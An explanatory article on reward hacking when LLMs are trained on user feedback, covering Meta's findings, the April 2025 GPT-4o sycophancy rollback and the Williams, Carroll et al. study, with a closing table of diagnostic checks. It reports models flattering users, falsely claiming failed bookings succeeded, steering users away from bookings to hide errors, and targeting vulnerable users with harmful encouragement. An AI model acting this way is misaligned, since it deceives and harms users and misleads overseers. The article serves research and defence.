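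Nie and colleagues also found that the reward doesn't cause every unwanted behavior. They removed all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis. The average number of emojis in the policy's responses still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. Changing the reward model would not have fixed this, so Meta also cleans the prompts.

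Test data can also hide the effect of training. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against the choice of one randomly selected annotator, accuracy barely changed with training, staying near 59%. On pairs where three annotators had agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Unanimous pairs give a clearer test, but they leave out responses on which people reasonably disagree.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

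Meta's A/B test caught version 12 because people used the product less. OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when early testers liked an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, longer account, published on 2 May, it said the update included better use of memory and newer data as well as the thumbs-based reward. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some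 cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The invented numbers below show how such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Thumbs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
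| Another change | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Main reward and thumbs | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Main reward and the other change | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The candid answer wins with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins with both. Testing the changes separately can't reveal this. OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the more important question is why those tests missed the problem.

OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy.

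The A/B test showed positive results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This was weak evidence that the new reward was safe, because thumbs ratings had also helped train the model. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same bias raises both the training reward and the test result. Choosing which version to release by its ratings is also a slow form of training on those ratings.

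Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their tests, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the older model available, but by then the update had reached the public in a product with 500 million weekly users.

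OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results are good. This last change addresses the decision in April, when no rule required the company to act on the warning it had.

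### What OpenAI has said since

In the first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback, without explaining the change, and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That measure avoids rewarding long sessions, but people may also return to an assistant that flatters them.

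The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score (lower is better) was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, the main model gave sycophantic responses less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users.

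Those are large reductions, and the results from real traffic are more informative than the fixed test. But if OpenAI used the same method to score both training and evaluations, a model could have learned to avoid what that method detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways. Independent human ratings would help rule this out.

OpenAI also continued to train part of ChatGPT on live reactions. GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. The company continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. The router can't write a flattering answer itself, so it has less room to exploit these signals than a chat model does, but it could still learn to choose whichever model flatters more.

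Schechner, Jin and Hagey (December 2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to user signals, specifically comparisons rather than thumbs ratings. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the data could make the model unsafe.

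Sycophancy is therefore a problem with comparisons as well as one-sided ratings. Asking a user to compare a candid answer with a flattering one removes the effect of how generously they rate in general, but not the effect of their preference for flattery.

The same article covered a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals". In the Futurism article *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets this as a plan to increase engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The phrase shows that OpenAI still considered user signals valuable, but it doesn't specify how much weight they would have or what would limit their influence.

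### When only a few users are vulnerable

The GPT-4o update affected so many conversations that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that misbehaves with only a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings could produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. In each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings, then used the new version to generate the next set. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

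The experiment had four settings. In the first, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to abuse drugs, and some gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the last, they asked political questions that revealed their own views.

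When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. It encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

The researchers then made the drug-use and similar conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% were vulnerable, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users while responding properly to the rest. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't directly call them gullible.

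The reward gave the model an incentive to treat users differently. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users like good advice and dislike encouragement, while the other 20 like encouragement and dislike good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 980 likes and 20 dislikes, while giving each user what they like earns 1,000 likes. The gain is small, but the ratings don't penalize treating users differently.

This also explains why ordinary tests can miss the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations will include two cases on average, and about 13% of such samples will include none. A general benchmark may contain no cases at all, because its questions lack the personal details that trigger the behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy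 and toxicity. Even when all users were exploitable, the scores often barely changed.

### Safeguards that failed in the simulation

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. Harmful behaviour in the personal-problem conversations barely decreased, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. The model scored better on the public benchmarks, which made it look safer than it was.

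They also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove harmful ones. They tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale for harm. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations and labelled them as negative examples. These filters often reduced the problem, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed these replies, and users who changed their minds never found out about the error.

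The filter recognised most of the harmful conversations about personal problems and politics, but the model still learned clearly harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Even with the worst examples removed, the ratings still favour harmful behaviour, so training on the milder examples can keep pushing the model towards it.

Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When asked to write out its thoughts before answering, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The reasoning rarely led to better advice.

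The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking advice setting was unrealistic because users who made the harmful choice went on to have a good experience. The study can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, or how often a current commercial model would learn it. But the results with 2% of users show that exploitable ratings can matter even when they are rare. The researchers also expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve, though they haven't demonstrated this. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two.

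The study gives another reason to keep annotators as the main source of reward. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But an assistant with memory may have information about a user's habits, worries and earlier conversations. That information helps it adapt an email to a supplier, but could also help it identify a user who rewards flattery.

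Williams and colleagues note that people can also plant votes to alter a model. A developer can defend against this by capping each account's influence and excluding coordinated votes.

### Checks for a live loop

A developer can look for many of these failures before and after each release. The tests in the table use information that the reward doesn't contain, such as counts of actions, expert judgements or answers to altered prompts. Some of the remedies come from the cases above, and others are based on the likely cause and haven't been tested in published work.

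| Symptom in the data | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tool calls become common on hard tasks | Training discards invalid examples | Compare the rate of broken calls on easy and hard tasks, counting every attempt | Include broken calls as failures |
| Questions increase and edits decrease | A question avoids the penalty for a bad edit | Check whether the model finishes the task after the user replies | Reward the finished task and subtract the cost of the user's time |
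| One reward model's win rate jumps while another's falls | The policy has moved to responses that the reward model can't judge | Ask annotators to compare the new responses, then run a small A/B test | Return to an earlier checkpoint and collect new comparisons |
| Likes cluster around thanks and goodbyes | Users react as they leave | Add a goodbye to an otherwise identical answer and compare the scores | Keep likes out of the main reward or remove the effect of the ending |
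| Predicted likes vary more between uses than between answers | The classifier recognises the type of request | Measure its accuracy separately within each use | Balance the labels within each use and train on comparisons that share a prompt |
| Answers score well after cheerful messages | The classifier relies on the user's earlier mood | Keep the answer fixed and change the mood of the earlier turns | Train on different answers to the same conversation |
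| Emojis or stock phrases increase in each version | The reward favours them, or the policy copies them from its prompts | Compare preferred and rejected answers, then remove the feature from the prompts | Clean the preference data, the prompts or both |
| Ratings rise while expert testers become uneasy | Users reward flattery | Ask the same question with opposite opinions from the user and see whether the facts change | Delay the release, reduce the weight on ratings and penalise sycophancy |
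| Harmful answers appear only with certain users | The model has learned who rewards them | Change only the user's personal details and compare the answers | Withdraw the model and stop using ratings from sensitive conversations as rewards |
| Ratings fall while the finished work improves, as in the Microsoft writing study | The better process takes users more time or effort | Have people who didn't use the assistant grade the work | Keep separate scores for quality and effort |
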